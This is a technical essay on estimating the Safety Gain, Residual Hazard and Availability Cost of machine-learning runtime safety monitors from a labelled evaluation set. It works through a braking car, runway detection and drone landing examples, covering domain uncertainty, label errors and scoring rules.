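# Estimating the Expected Safety and Mission Returns of a System from a Labelled Evaluation Set When Its Operational Design Domain Is Unknown

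## The quantities to be estimated and why they cannot be computed

The expected safety return of an automated system measures how safely events unfold after the system acts, averaged over all the conditions it will meet in use. The expected mission return is the same kind of average for progress on the system's task. Engineers want both figures before they put a self-driving car or a drone into service, especially one that relies on machine learning, because a learned model's errors are hard to predict.

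Nobody can compute either average exactly, and the definitions in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) show why. The paper is about runtime monitors, which accept or reject each output of a model while the system is running, but the returns it defines also apply to systems without a monitor.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

One example is a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car is travelling along a city road when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A camera feeds images to an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. The emergency brake stops the car whenever a pedestrian box overlaps a fixed region of the image that covers the area in front of the car. The car drives on if the detector misses the pedestrian, and it may stop unnecessarily if the detector draws a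 box where there is no pedestrian.

The monitor in this example makes two checks. It measures the contrast of each image, which drops in fog or when the camera blurs, and it compares boxes from one frame to the next, since a box that suddenly appears in front of the car may be a false detection. If either check fails, the monitor replaces the car's normal reaction with a stop, but it does not produce better detections.

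The operational design domain, $D$, is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a car, these include road types, speed ranges and weather. The input distribution, $p(x)$, describes how often each input $x$ occurs in operation, whereas $D$ determines only which inputs can occur. The model $f$ turns an input, here a camera image, into a prediction. It is meant to approximate the ideal function $f^*$, which gives the correct prediction for every input in the domain. The monitor is $m$, and $(f,m)$ stands for the model and monitor working together.

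Let $z$ be the state of the world at one moment, meaning the car and everything around it. A safety reward $r^S(z)$ scores how safe that state is, and a mission reward $r^M(z)$ scores progress on the task. The designers choose the mission reward, while the safety reward comes out of the system's hazard analysis. A car running normally down the road scores high on safety; a car in the act of hitting someone scores very low. The two returns add up these scores over the states that follow a prediction made at time $t$, until the episode ends at time $T$:

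$$R^S_f(x_t)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^S\big(z_k \mid f(x_t)\big) \qquad R^M_f(x_t)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r^M\big(z_k \mid f(x_t)\big)$$

The sums cover later states because the harm from a bad prediction usually occurs later. For example, missing a pedestrian in one frame does no harm if the detector finds her in the next, but does great harm if it never finds her.

Guerin and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the input represents the whole world state and that the next state depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property). A camera image does not fully meet the first assumption, since a child behind a parked van is part of the world state but does not appear in the image. They also accept that the sequence of later states is most likely random, so it is best to read each return as an average over the possible sequences.

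### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Three measures follow, each a difference between two expected returns. Safety Gain (SG) is the expected safety return with the monitor minus the expected safety return without it:

$$SG=\int_D p(x)\,\big[R^S_{(f,m)}(x)-R^S_f(x)\big]\,dx$$

SG is the average difference in safety with and without the monitor, with each input weighted by how often it would come up in operation. SG can be negative. Ferreira, Guérin et al. (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that emergency braking, a common response to an alarm, may itself be unsafe for a car on a highway.

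Residual Hazard (RH) is the expected safety return of a perfect model minus that of the monitored system, so it covers the danger that remains after the monitor has done its work:

$$RH=\int_D p(x)\,\big[R^S_{f^*}(x)-R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\big]\,dx$$

Availability Cost (AC) is the expected mission return lost by adding the monitor. For the braking car it is mostly time spent standing still:

$$AC=\int_D p(x)\,\big[R^M_f(x)-R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\big]\,dx$$

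SG and RH are linked. Add their integrals and the monitored term $R^S_{(f,m)}$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

$$SG+RH=\int_D p(x)\,\big[R^S_{f^*}(x)-R^S_f(x)\big]\,dx$$

The right-hand side is the total hazard of the unmonitored model, and the monitor has dropped out of it. For a given model, domain and input distribution the total is therefore fixed, and a monitor only decides how much of it moves from RH to SG. (The sentence that introduces this identity in the 2022 paper names AC and RH as the complementary pair. That is a slip. The equation adds SG and RH, and AC is an amount of mission return, which could not complete a sum of hazards.)

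The identity holds in published figures. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They scored the network's output on each of 2,212 test images as right or wrong, and it was wrong on 0.202 of them. A monitor that checked the aircraft's position and attitude had an SG of 0.046 and an RH of 0.156. Another, which inspected the network's internal features, had 0.040 and 0.162, and three monitors in series had 0.097 and 0.105. Each pair sums to 0.202. The total changes with the inputs, and when the heaviest random noise was added to the images, the same network was wrong on 0.816 of them.

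*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also applies all three measures to a perception monitor, assuming that its samples cover the domain well.

### When perfect perception is not the safest

Guerin and colleagues assume that $f^*$ achieves the highest possible safety and mission returns at every time step. This is a strong assumption, because the returns from correct perception depend on how the car reacts to it.

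Suppose a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. A perfect detector reports her at once, but the car still hits her. A worse detector that had falsely reported a pedestrian two seconds earlier would have stopped the car in time, so $f^*$ does not maximise safety in this scenario. The simulated car avoids much of this difficulty because it stops from one frame to the next, whereas a real car needs distance to brake. The paper describes this instant stopping as a simplification.

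If the assumption fails, RH becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the safety return is 1 for no collision and 0 for a collision. If the car collides in 2 of 100 cases even with perfect perception, and in 5 of 100 with its actual model and monitor, then RH is 0.03 while the collision rate is 0.05, so RH omits two fifths of the remaining collision risk. Now suppose an overcautious monitor stops the car so often that collisions fall to 1 in 100. RH is then −0.01, because the monitored car collides less often than the car with perfect perception. The identity for SG + RH still holds algebraically, but the sum now measures only the hazard that perception errors add, not the hazard from the rest of the car.

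### The future after a prediction

The returns cannot be computed even for a single known image. Computing them would require an exact model of how the car and its whole environment behave, in all weather and lighting, from the moment the image is taken until the end of the episode. No such model exists for most systems of practical interest.

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much the outcome of a perception error can depend on the rest of the system. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019), but the software classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that after each change the software ignored the object's tracking history when it predicted a new path. Another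 rule then suppressed emergency braking for one second. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber's engineers had added that rule to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. In doing so, they gave up some safety return for mission return. The human operator began to brake only after the collision. Nobody could have computed the consequences of the first misclassification from the sensor data and the correct label alone.

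Other perception errors have no consequences. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which might not change the car's behaviour. They call the effect of perception errors on the safety of a whole system "an unsolved problem".

The measures are also hard to compute because they are differences. SG compares what happens with the monitor to what happens without it, starting from the same input, but a drive on a real road yields only one of the two. A simulator can run both from the same starting point, but simulated streets differ from real ones in ways that matter. The practical solution is to approximate each return with a rule that scores an input from whatever information is available.

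### The domain and the ideal function

Even if someone could foresee every consequence of every prediction, they could not compute the integrals, because the integrals run over $D$ and nobody knows exactly where $D$ ends. RH also needs $f^*$, which nobody can write down.

The idea of an operational design domain began in car safety, and Europe's aviation regulator has since adopted it. Dario and colleagues consider it poorly defined because it can mean either the conditions people ideally expect or the narrower set that engineers manage to specify. Their own domain for runway detection gives ranges for the aircraft's distance, two approach angles, roll, pitch and yaw, and it requires clear daylight. When they compared a dataset made for this task with those ranges, only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (about 64%) fell inside. They could not check the weather condition because the dataset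 does not record weather.

A precisely specified boundary can also be wrong. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical take-off component that engineers specify for speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off, so the actual operational domain might extend to Mach 0.5, and the engineers would discover this only in service.

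Knowing the boundary would not be enough to determine $f^*$. An engineer could specify every range in the landing approach exactly and still have no rule for getting from the pixels of an image to the outline of the runway. People can supply the value of $f^*$ for one image at a time, by looking at it and drawing the outline. Guerin and colleagues therefore fall back on an average over a finite set of labelled examples.

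The missing specification is usually the reason for using machine learning, not an oversight that more careful engineering would repair. Where engineers can state a rule, they program it. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory, which can compare its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. On a road, the same rule would stop the car for everything, because such a laser signal is not enough to tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. A camera image contains the information, but no one has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Engineers therefore train a network on examples, and the intended behaviour is inferred from data "rather than being specified and programmed", as Kaakai and colleagues put it. Anyone who had $f^*$ in a usable form would install it in the car and would need neither $f$ nor a monitor to catch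 the errors of $f$.

### What can occur and how often

The phrase "unknown domain" covers both not knowing what can occur and not knowing how often it occurs, and the two affect the integrals differently.

The simplest case makes the difference visible. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, counts every wrong answer as a failure and defines the probability of failure as

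$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of possible inputs, $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model is wrong on $x$ and 0 if it is right, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is the probability of that input. Someone who does not know what can occur has the wrong $X$, and the cases left out add nothing to the sum, however badly the model does on them. Someone who does not know how often things occur has the right cases with the wrong weights.

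A list of operating conditions for the braking car can easily leave out pedestrians' clothing. The US motoring organisation AAA tested automatic brakes at night with pedestrians in high-visibility clothing, and AASHTO Journal reported effects that ranged from improved avoidance to a complete loss of detection. If a domain is described only by road type, speed, weather and light, a pedestrian in a reflective jacket falls inside it even though no one considered clothing. Kaakai and colleagues call data "novelty" if they lie within a domain as described but would have been excluded by a fuller description with at least one more parameter. They warn that such data may be undetectable in operation, since engineers who knew what to look for would already have added the parameter.

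The Tempe car had a stated domain too. It could drive itself by day or night, but only on non-highway routes that Uber had mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. Those limits did not exclude a person crossing the street at night away from a crosswalk. Yet the NTSB found that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, though it might still predict a crossing for someone it had continually classified as a pedestrian. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) compiled a list of factors for validating autonomous vehicles and conceded that any such list is "unlikely to be complete".

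Engineers know that a system will encounter dark roads, but they may not know how often. Research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, summarised by Claims Journal (2025), found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts the pedestrian crash rate by 27% but has a negligible effect on dark roads. The 27% therefore depends on the mix of light and dark conditions. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that come from dark roads. The expected safety return is then $q$ times the average return in the dark plus $(1-q)$ times the average return in the light. An engineer who knew both averages exactly could still get the expected return wrong by using the wrong $q$.

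A description of the domain can include how often situations occur. Kaakai and colleagues allow for distributions of occurrence "when relevant". Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a structured list of everything in the domain is not enough for testing a learned system unless each class of situation on it has a probability. Records of past operation can supply some of those probabilities, such as the share of driving done at night. They help less with a kind of situation that is missing from the list, because no one can count it until it appears in the records and someone recognises it as new.

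## Replacing the integral with an average over labelled examples

Guerin and colleagues make two substitutions to turn the integrals into something an engineer can compute. They replace each return with its rule-based approximation, marked with a hat. They also replace the integral over $D$ with an average over an evaluation set, a finite collection of inputs with their correct answers:

$$D_{\text{eval}}=\{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)\},\qquad x_i\in D,\quad y_i=f^*(x_i)$$

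The labels $y_i$ stand in for the ideal function, which RH now needs only at these $n$ inputs. The three estimators are then

$$\widehat{SG}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)-\hat R^S_f(x_i)\big]$$

$$\widehat{RH}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat R^S_{f^*}(x_i)-\hat R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)\big]$$

$$\widehat{AC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat R^M_f(x_i)-\hat R^M_{(f,m)}(x_i)\big]$$

An engineer can calculate every term with the same scoring rule. The engineer applies it with a monitor that never rejects anything to get the return of the model alone, and replaces the prediction with the label to get the return of the perfect model.

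The formulas no longer contain the input distribution $p(x)$, and every example now has the same weight, $1/n$. A common situation counts for more than a rare one only if it appears more often in the set. The estimates therefore depend on how the examples were collected.

### A thousand images

The simplest scoring rule treats every error alike. The safety return is 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the model is right and the monitor rejects its output, and 1 otherwise.

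Suppose an engineer has 1,000 labelled street images. The model gets 50 of them wrong. The monitor rejects 30 of those 50, and 95 of the 950 images the model gets right.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Model right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Without the monitor, the safety return is 0 on 50 images, so it averages 0.950. With the monitor, it is 0 on 20 images and averages 0.980. A perfect model would average 1.000. SG is therefore 0.980 − 0.950 = 0.030, and RH is 1.000 − 0.980 = 0.020. The mission return averages 1.000 without the monitor and 0.905 with it, so AC is 1.000 − 0.905 = 0.095.

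SG and RH add up to 0.050, the error prevalence of the set. This total does not depend on the monitor, so it can be used to check the arithmetic. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on a network that classifies small photographs. Their published SG and RH add up to 0.324 for one monitor and 0.325 for the other, which agree to within rounding.

The check fails for the five monitors compared in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. All five monitored the same object detector, but the sum of their SG and RH figures ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. The validation set held 2,626 images, of which 87% fell inside the specified domain, so the gap corresponds to about 180 images. The monitors may have run on different subsets, or someone may have miscopied a figure, but the totals are not enough to tell which. Even a correct total would not show that the set is representative,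 because SG and RH would still add up if model errors were five times as common in the set as on the road.

### Why the average approaches the integral

Write $\hat d(x)=\hat R^S_{(f,m)}(x)-\hat R^S_f(x)$ for the difference that the monitor makes on one input. If each $x_i$ comes from $p(x)$, the expected value of $\hat d(x_i)$ is the integral of $\hat d$ weighted by $p$. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so

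$$E\big[\widehat{SG}\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E\big[\hat d(x_i)\big]=\int_D p(x)\,\hat d(x)\,dx$$

The estimator is therefore unbiased: over many evaluation sets drawn in the same way, the estimates average out to the integral. This is true even for a set of one image, and it does not require the images to be independent. Independence matters for the spread of the estimates. If the draws are independent and $\hat d$ has variance $\sigma^2$, then

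$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{SG}\big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

As $n$ grows, the variance falls towards zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, so does the probability that the estimate differs from the integral by more than any fixed amount. The same proof works for RH and AC with their own differences in place of $\hat d$.

If the images come from some other distribution $q(x)$, the equation for the expectation fails, and as more images are collected the estimate converges to the integral of $\hat d$ weighted by $q$ instead of $p$. If the images come from $p(x)$ but resemble one another, the expectation is still right but the equation for the variance fails. Dario and colleagues tested on 2,212 images of 79 runways, about 28 per runway. When they divided their development data, they kept all images of a runway in the same subset because such images are so similar. This similarity also makes an estimate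 from the 2,212 test images less precise than one from 2,212 independent images.

The proof also requires the model and monitor to be fixed before anyone draws the evaluation set. If an engineer tries ten rejection thresholds on the evaluation images and reports the one with the highest SG, $\hat d$ depends on the sample, and the reported gain will tend to be too high.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of a non-random draw on a collection of chatbot conversations in which users had graded every response, so the true average grade was known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The estimates stayed biased as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true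 value far less than 95% of the time. Nobody could have detected the problem from the labelled sample alone, because it contains no record of what the selection left out.

An average over a set of examples correctly describes that set even if it isn't a random sample. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed list of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Similarly, the SG of 0.030 describes the 1,000 images, and using it as an estimate for the road requires an assumption about where those images came from.

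### What "representative" contains

Guerin and colleagues call that assumption representativeness, meaning that the set is "large enough and was sampled from the expected application context". They assume it in their own experiments but warn that in practice it would need strong justification. Other authors define representativeness differently, but for these estimators it is useful to split it into conditions that can fail separately.

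**The inputs lie in the domain.** This condition failed in the runway experiment. One of the monitors rejected every image taken from outside the specified landing approach. Its SG and AC add up to the share of images it rejected, 0.205, so about a fifth of the test images lay outside the domain. The published figures imply that the network was wrong on about 22% of those images and about 20% of the rest, so including them hardly changed the overall error rate. There was also a good reason to include them, since a monitor that checks the aircraft's position would have nothing to reject if every image came from an allowed position.

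**The inputs occur in the same proportions as in operation.** Wiesbrock points out that testers of conventional software already aim for coverage, meaning they try to include every important kind of case, but that the need to match how often each kind occurs is new with machine learning. A set with equal numbers of images from day, night, rain and fog covers all four conditions, but its unweighted average estimates performance on a road where fog is as common as daylight.

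**The inputs are numerous and independent enough.** The rarer the errors are, the more inputs are needed. In the example, RH is calculated from 20 of the 1,000 images. A better model that erred on one in 10,000 images on average would make no errors on a set of 1,000 about 90% of the time, and the estimates of SG and RH would then both be zero for any monitor.

Guerin and colleagues **assume that the labels are correct**, because they define the evaluation set with $y_i=f^*(x_i)$. In practice, a label is one person's answer or the combined answer of several people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a label as a noisy measurement of the true label.

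### Four sources of error

These conditions, together with the scoring rule, account for the whole difference between an estimate and the true value. Let $d$ be the difference in true returns, $\hat d$ the difference in approximate returns with correct labels, and $\tilde d$ the same difference with the labels actually in the set. Let $q$ be the distribution that the images really came from. Then

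$$\begin{aligned}\widehat{SG}-SG={}&\big(E_p[\hat d]-E_p[d]\big) && \text{scoring error}\\&+\big(E_q[\hat d]-E_p[\hat d]\big) && \text{selection bias}\\&+\big(E_q[\tilde d]-E_q[\hat d]\big) && \text{label error}\\&+\big(\widehat{SG}-E_q[\tilde d]\big) && \text{sampling noise}\end{aligned}$$

The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. The four errors can have different signs, so two large errors may happen to offset each other and leave the estimate close to the truth.

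Only sampling noise shrinks as the set grows. In the 1,000-image example, the SG of 0.030 has a standard deviation of about 0.005 from sampling noise, assuming independent images. With 100,000 images this would fall to about 0.0005, but the other three errors would not change, so the estimate could be precise and still wrong.

Survey researchers have long divided up error this way, calling it total survey error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts the idea to tests scored by language models. On a safety benchmark with 141 responses, the choice of scoring model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and adding responses would not reduce that part.

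Scoring error arises because the score comes from a rule rather than from the real consequences. Under the rule in the example, missing a pedestrian and mistaking a tree for a street lamp count as equally bad.

Label error can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose that in 10 of the 1,000 images a pedestrian stands in deep shadow, and the annotator, the model and the monitor all overlook her. These images are among the 855 recorded as right and accepted. The model is actually wrong on 60 images, so the true RH is 0.030 instead of 0.020, while SG remains 0.030. The arithmetic check still passes, because SG and the faulty RH add up to 0.050, the error prevalence according to the faulty labels.

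The opposite mistake also occurs. If the detector finds a pedestrian whom the annotator missed, the rule counts a correct detection as an error.

Such faults are common in published datasets. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people re-examine the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of street images, and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. At that rate, a set of 1,000 images would contain 33 wrong labels, compared with the 50 model errors in the example.

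How much missing labels matter depends on which objects the system needs to detect. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated KITTI for seven kinds of object. They found missing boxes equal to 57.4% of the original total when they counted everything, including objects in regions that the first annotators had deliberately skipped. The figure fell to 2.4% when they counted only objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators identified with high agreement. Many of the missing objects are thus small, and a braking system may be able to ignore them until they come closer.

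Correcting the labels in that experiment changed the detectors' scores but mostly did not change their ranking, and the 2021 study of ten test sets also found stable rankings. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two detectors, but it does not help with estimating an expected safety return, where the score itself is the result.

More labels of the same quality do not help either. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) illustrates this with an analysis of job postings. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at every sample size when the labels were correct, but less than 10% of the time at 10,000 postings when the labels came from a language model.

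### A monitor that changes what the camera sees

All three integrals use the same $p(x)$, with and without the monitor. But a monitor that stops the car also changes which images come next.

Suppose a recorded drive has 100 frames, and frames 46 to 55 are foggy. The model handles all 100 correctly, and the monitor rejects the 10 foggy ones. Scoring each image separately gives an AC of 0.10. On the road, however, the monitor would stop the car at frame 46. The car would then stay in the fog, so the monitor would keep rejecting images and the car would stand still for the remaining 55 frames. If the mission score is 1 for a moving car and 0 for a stationary one, the true loss is 0.55 per frame.

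Guerin and colleagues note that any state along a drive can start a new scenario, so $p(x)$ can be treated as a distribution of starting points. This answers the objection when each return is calculated from its own run to the end of the episode. Starting from frame 1, a simulator would record 45 moving frames with the monitor and 100 without it, giving the correct difference of 55. The returns then account for the changed images, and $p(x)$ only has to describe where the scenarios begin.

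The answer also works when a rejection has no effect on later inputs. Dario and colleagues score each runway image independently, which is reasonable if the aircraft continues down the same approach after the monitor discards an image, but less reasonable if the rejection makes the crew abandon the landing. The answer does not work for the car in the fog when each image is scored separately, because the score then omits the later consequences of a rejection.

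The performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), shows exactly what the scores must contain. It compares two policies, or rules for choosing actions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a version in which the difference between their returns over an episode is a sum over the states that one policy visits. Each term compares the two policies' actions in that state, valuing each action by what would follow if the other policy took over. Images recorded without a monitor are therefore good enough, provided that each score counts what would happen afterwards with the monitor switched on.

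The foggy drive confirms this. At each of frames 46 to 54, driving on would give the car one moving frame before the monitor stopped it at the next foggy image, so stopping loses 1 frame each time, or 9 in total. At frame 55, driving on would take the car out of the fog and give it 46 moving frames, so stopping there loses 46, which brings the total to 55.

If we instead calculate the scores assuming the monitor is off afterwards, each stop loses one frame and the sum is 10, the same as the image-by-image figure. The reinforcement-learning paper *Muesli* (2021) gives the missing term, which depends on how much more often the new policy visits each state than the old one did. The monitored car spends 55 frames at the edge of the fog, where the recorded car spent one, and this accounts for the other 45 lost frames.

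### Selective prediction

Machine-learning researchers had earlier defined measures for selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) defines two: the share of inputs that the system accepts, and the selective risk, which is the average loss on those inputs. The paper calls the accepted share "coverage", which is unrelated to whether an evaluation set covers its domain. In the 1,000-image example, the accepted share is 0.875 and the selective risk is 20/875, or about 0.023.

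The selective risk is higher than the RH of 0.020 because it divides by the 875 accepted images instead of all 1,000. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "generalized risk" that divides by all inputs. With the simple scoring rule, generalized risk is the same quantity as RH.

Guerin and colleagues object that the selective-prediction measures cannot capture the harm that wrong rejections do to safety or availability. The objection is strongest for safety. Suppose 5 of the 95 needless stops cause a rear-end collision as serious as an accepted error. The safety return on those 5 images falls from 1 to 0, so SG drops to 0.025 and RH rises to 0.025. The accepted share, the selective risk and the generalized risk do not change, because a rejected image adds nothing to the loss, whatever its consequences.

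The objection is weaker for availability. The accepted share already shows that the monitor rejected 125 images. Anyone who also knows the selective risk and the model's error prevalence can work out that 30 of those rejections were justified and 95 were not, which gives the AC of 0.095. Geifman and El-Yaniv also mention an older approach that applies a fixed penalty, chosen by the user, to each refusal to answer. This would penalise stopping, but by the same amount on an empty side street as on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

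## Scoring each example for safety and for mission

The simplest rules for approximating the safety and mission returns check whether the model's output was right. The most elaborate rules run a simulator to the end of the episode and record what happened.

Guerin and colleagues ran three experiments, on a photo classifier, the braking car and a drone that makes emergency landings. In each, they scored the same monitors by two rules, and the choice of rule changed how good the monitors looked.

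### Scoring errors

The rule in the thousand-image example needs only labels, predictions and the monitor's decisions. Under this rule, SG divided by the error prevalence is the monitor's recall, the share of errors that it rejects. AC divided by the share of correct outputs is the monitor's false positive rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

The rule treats all errors alike because it contains no information about the system that uses the model. In an example from Guerin and colleagues, a car that mistakes a 30 limit for a 20 limit drives too slowly, while one that mistakes a stop sign for a 30 limit may drive into crossing traffic. Herd and Burton (2024) argue more generally in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that measures such as accuracy and recall evaluate safety risk only partially and indirectly.

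Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a predicted steering angle is almost always slightly off, and a detector may find three pedestrians out of four. Dario and colleagues counted a runway image as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one that was not there. They accepted a predicted box only if the area it shared with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, was at least 0.7, whereas most applications use 0.5.

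The choice of threshold can change the score. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size, shifted 20 pixels to one side. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, a ratio of 0.67. The network is scored as finding the runway if the threshold is 0.5, but as missing it if the threshold is 0.7. Whether a 20-pixel error matters for safety depends on how the aircraft uses the box.

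### Scoring altered images

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Guerin and colleagues trained a small network that classified 79% of the test images correctly, then changed the brightness of the 10,000 test images to create faulty inputs. They built two monitors that reject images unlike those in the training set. One compares features from inside the classifier, and the other uses features from an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. They set the thresholds to reject 30% of the training images.

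Scored by the classifier's errors, the results were:

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

A reader can calculate recall and false positive rates from the table, which does not list them. The autoencoder monitor rejected 57% of the errors (its recall) and 45% of the correct outputs (its false positive rate). The classifier-feature monitor rejected 23% of each, so it did no better than rejecting 23% of the images at random.

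The second rule ignores the classifier's answers. It gives a safety return of 0 if the monitor accepts an altered image, and a mission return of 0 if the monitor rejects an unaltered one. Under this rule, Guerin and colleagues found that the autoencoder monitor had a much higher SG than the other monitor, and concluded that its features better reveal a change in brightness.

This rule treats the model as always right on unaltered images and never usable on altered ones. But the model was wrong on 21% of the unaltered test images. Under this rule, a monitor that rejects one of those errors gains no safety return and loses mission return.

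The runway experiment shows how much the two rules can differ. When Dario and colleagues added their heaviest fog to all 2,212 test images, the network was wrong on 29.3% of them. A monitor that checks simple image properties, such as brightness and saturation, rejected 94.7% of the images. It had an SG of 0.281 and an AC of 0.666 when scored by errors. Scoring by alteration would raise the SG to 0.947 and lower the AC to zero, because every image had fog and every rejection would count as correct.

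The second rule can still make sense. If nobody has shown that a network works in heavy fog, an engineer may want the monitor to reject foggy images even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for such images because they expect these images to be rare.

### Scoring accidents

For the second experiment, Guerin and colleagues ran the braking-car scenario 53 times, with 220 frames per run. They added twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, rain, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels, most at several strengths.

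The first rule scored each frame by whether the detector had missed a pedestrian or drawn a false box. The second rule scored what happened to the car. Its safety reward was −1 in a frame with a collision and 0 otherwise, and its mission reward was 1 while the car was moving and 0 while it stood still. Once the car braked, it did not move again in that run.

| Scored by | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
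| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and stops | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with little downside under the first rule. Under the second, it prevented half the accidents but cut driving by 80%.

The safety figures differ because most errors caused no accident. The detector was wrong in about a quarter of the frames, possibly as many as 2,900, but without the monitor the car hit the pedestrian in only 8 runs. A false box at the edge of the image, for example, does not trigger the brake. The dangerous errors are repeated failures to detect the pedestrian in front of the car, and a monitor can catch most errors but still miss these.

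The availability figures differ because one alarm ended the drive, much as on the foggy drive. If the car would otherwise have driven for all 220 frames, a single false alarm at frame 44 lowers availability by less than 0.005 when scored by errors and by 0.80 when scored by outcome. The 0.80 figure also depends on the assumption that the stop is permanent. A real car could drive on when the alarm cleared, so its AC would probably be lower.

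A monitor that ignored the camera and kept the car parked in a random half of the runs would have done better on average. It would prevent half the accidents, as the real monitor did, but lose at most 50% of the driving instead of 80%. Guerin and colleagues do not make this comparison, and with only eight accidents the margin of error is wide. Still, someone who looked only at the error-based figures would not have suspected a problem.

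Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar finding by Haq and colleagues, whose simulations revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed.

### Counting each accident once

The safety return of a frame is the sum of the rewards of all later frames, so a collision lowers the return of every frame before it. If the only collision in a run of 220 frames occurs at frame 150, each of the 149 earlier frames has a return of −1, and the average over the run is −0.68. If the collision lasts for ten frames, the earlier frames each have a return of −10, and the average is about −7.

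The average also depends on when the accident happens. A collision that injures a pedestrian at frame 200 counts about four times as much as an equally severe one at frame 50, because 199 frames come before it instead of 49.

An average of this kind is the expected return from a randomly chosen frame, not the accident rate. Guerin and colleagues probably counted each accident once per run, since their figure of 0.075 matches 4 accidents in 53 runs. An engineer can get an accident rate from the same formulas by using only the return from the first frame of each run and counting only the first frame of a collision.

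### Scoring the landing site

The third experiment used a landing system from *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022). In an emergency, the drone photographs the city from about 50 metres up. A network labels every pixel of a reduced copy of the photograph with a class such as road, building or tree. Software then finds candidate landing sites that contain no roads, buildings or cars, and ranks them by hazard.

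Starting with the best candidate, the monitor runs the network again on a small patch of the full-resolution photograph. It rejects the site if a forbidden pixel appears. If it rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

The test used 70 photographs, each in its original form and once with each of five kinds of fault, making 420 images in total. Guerin and colleagues did not calculate AC, because the only goal of an emergency landing is to keep people safe.

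The first rule scores every candidate, with a return of 0 if the site is unsafe and the monitor accepts it. The second scores only the place where the drone would land:

$$S=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the site contains a forbidden pixel}\\ \kappa+(1-\kappa)(1-\bar h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

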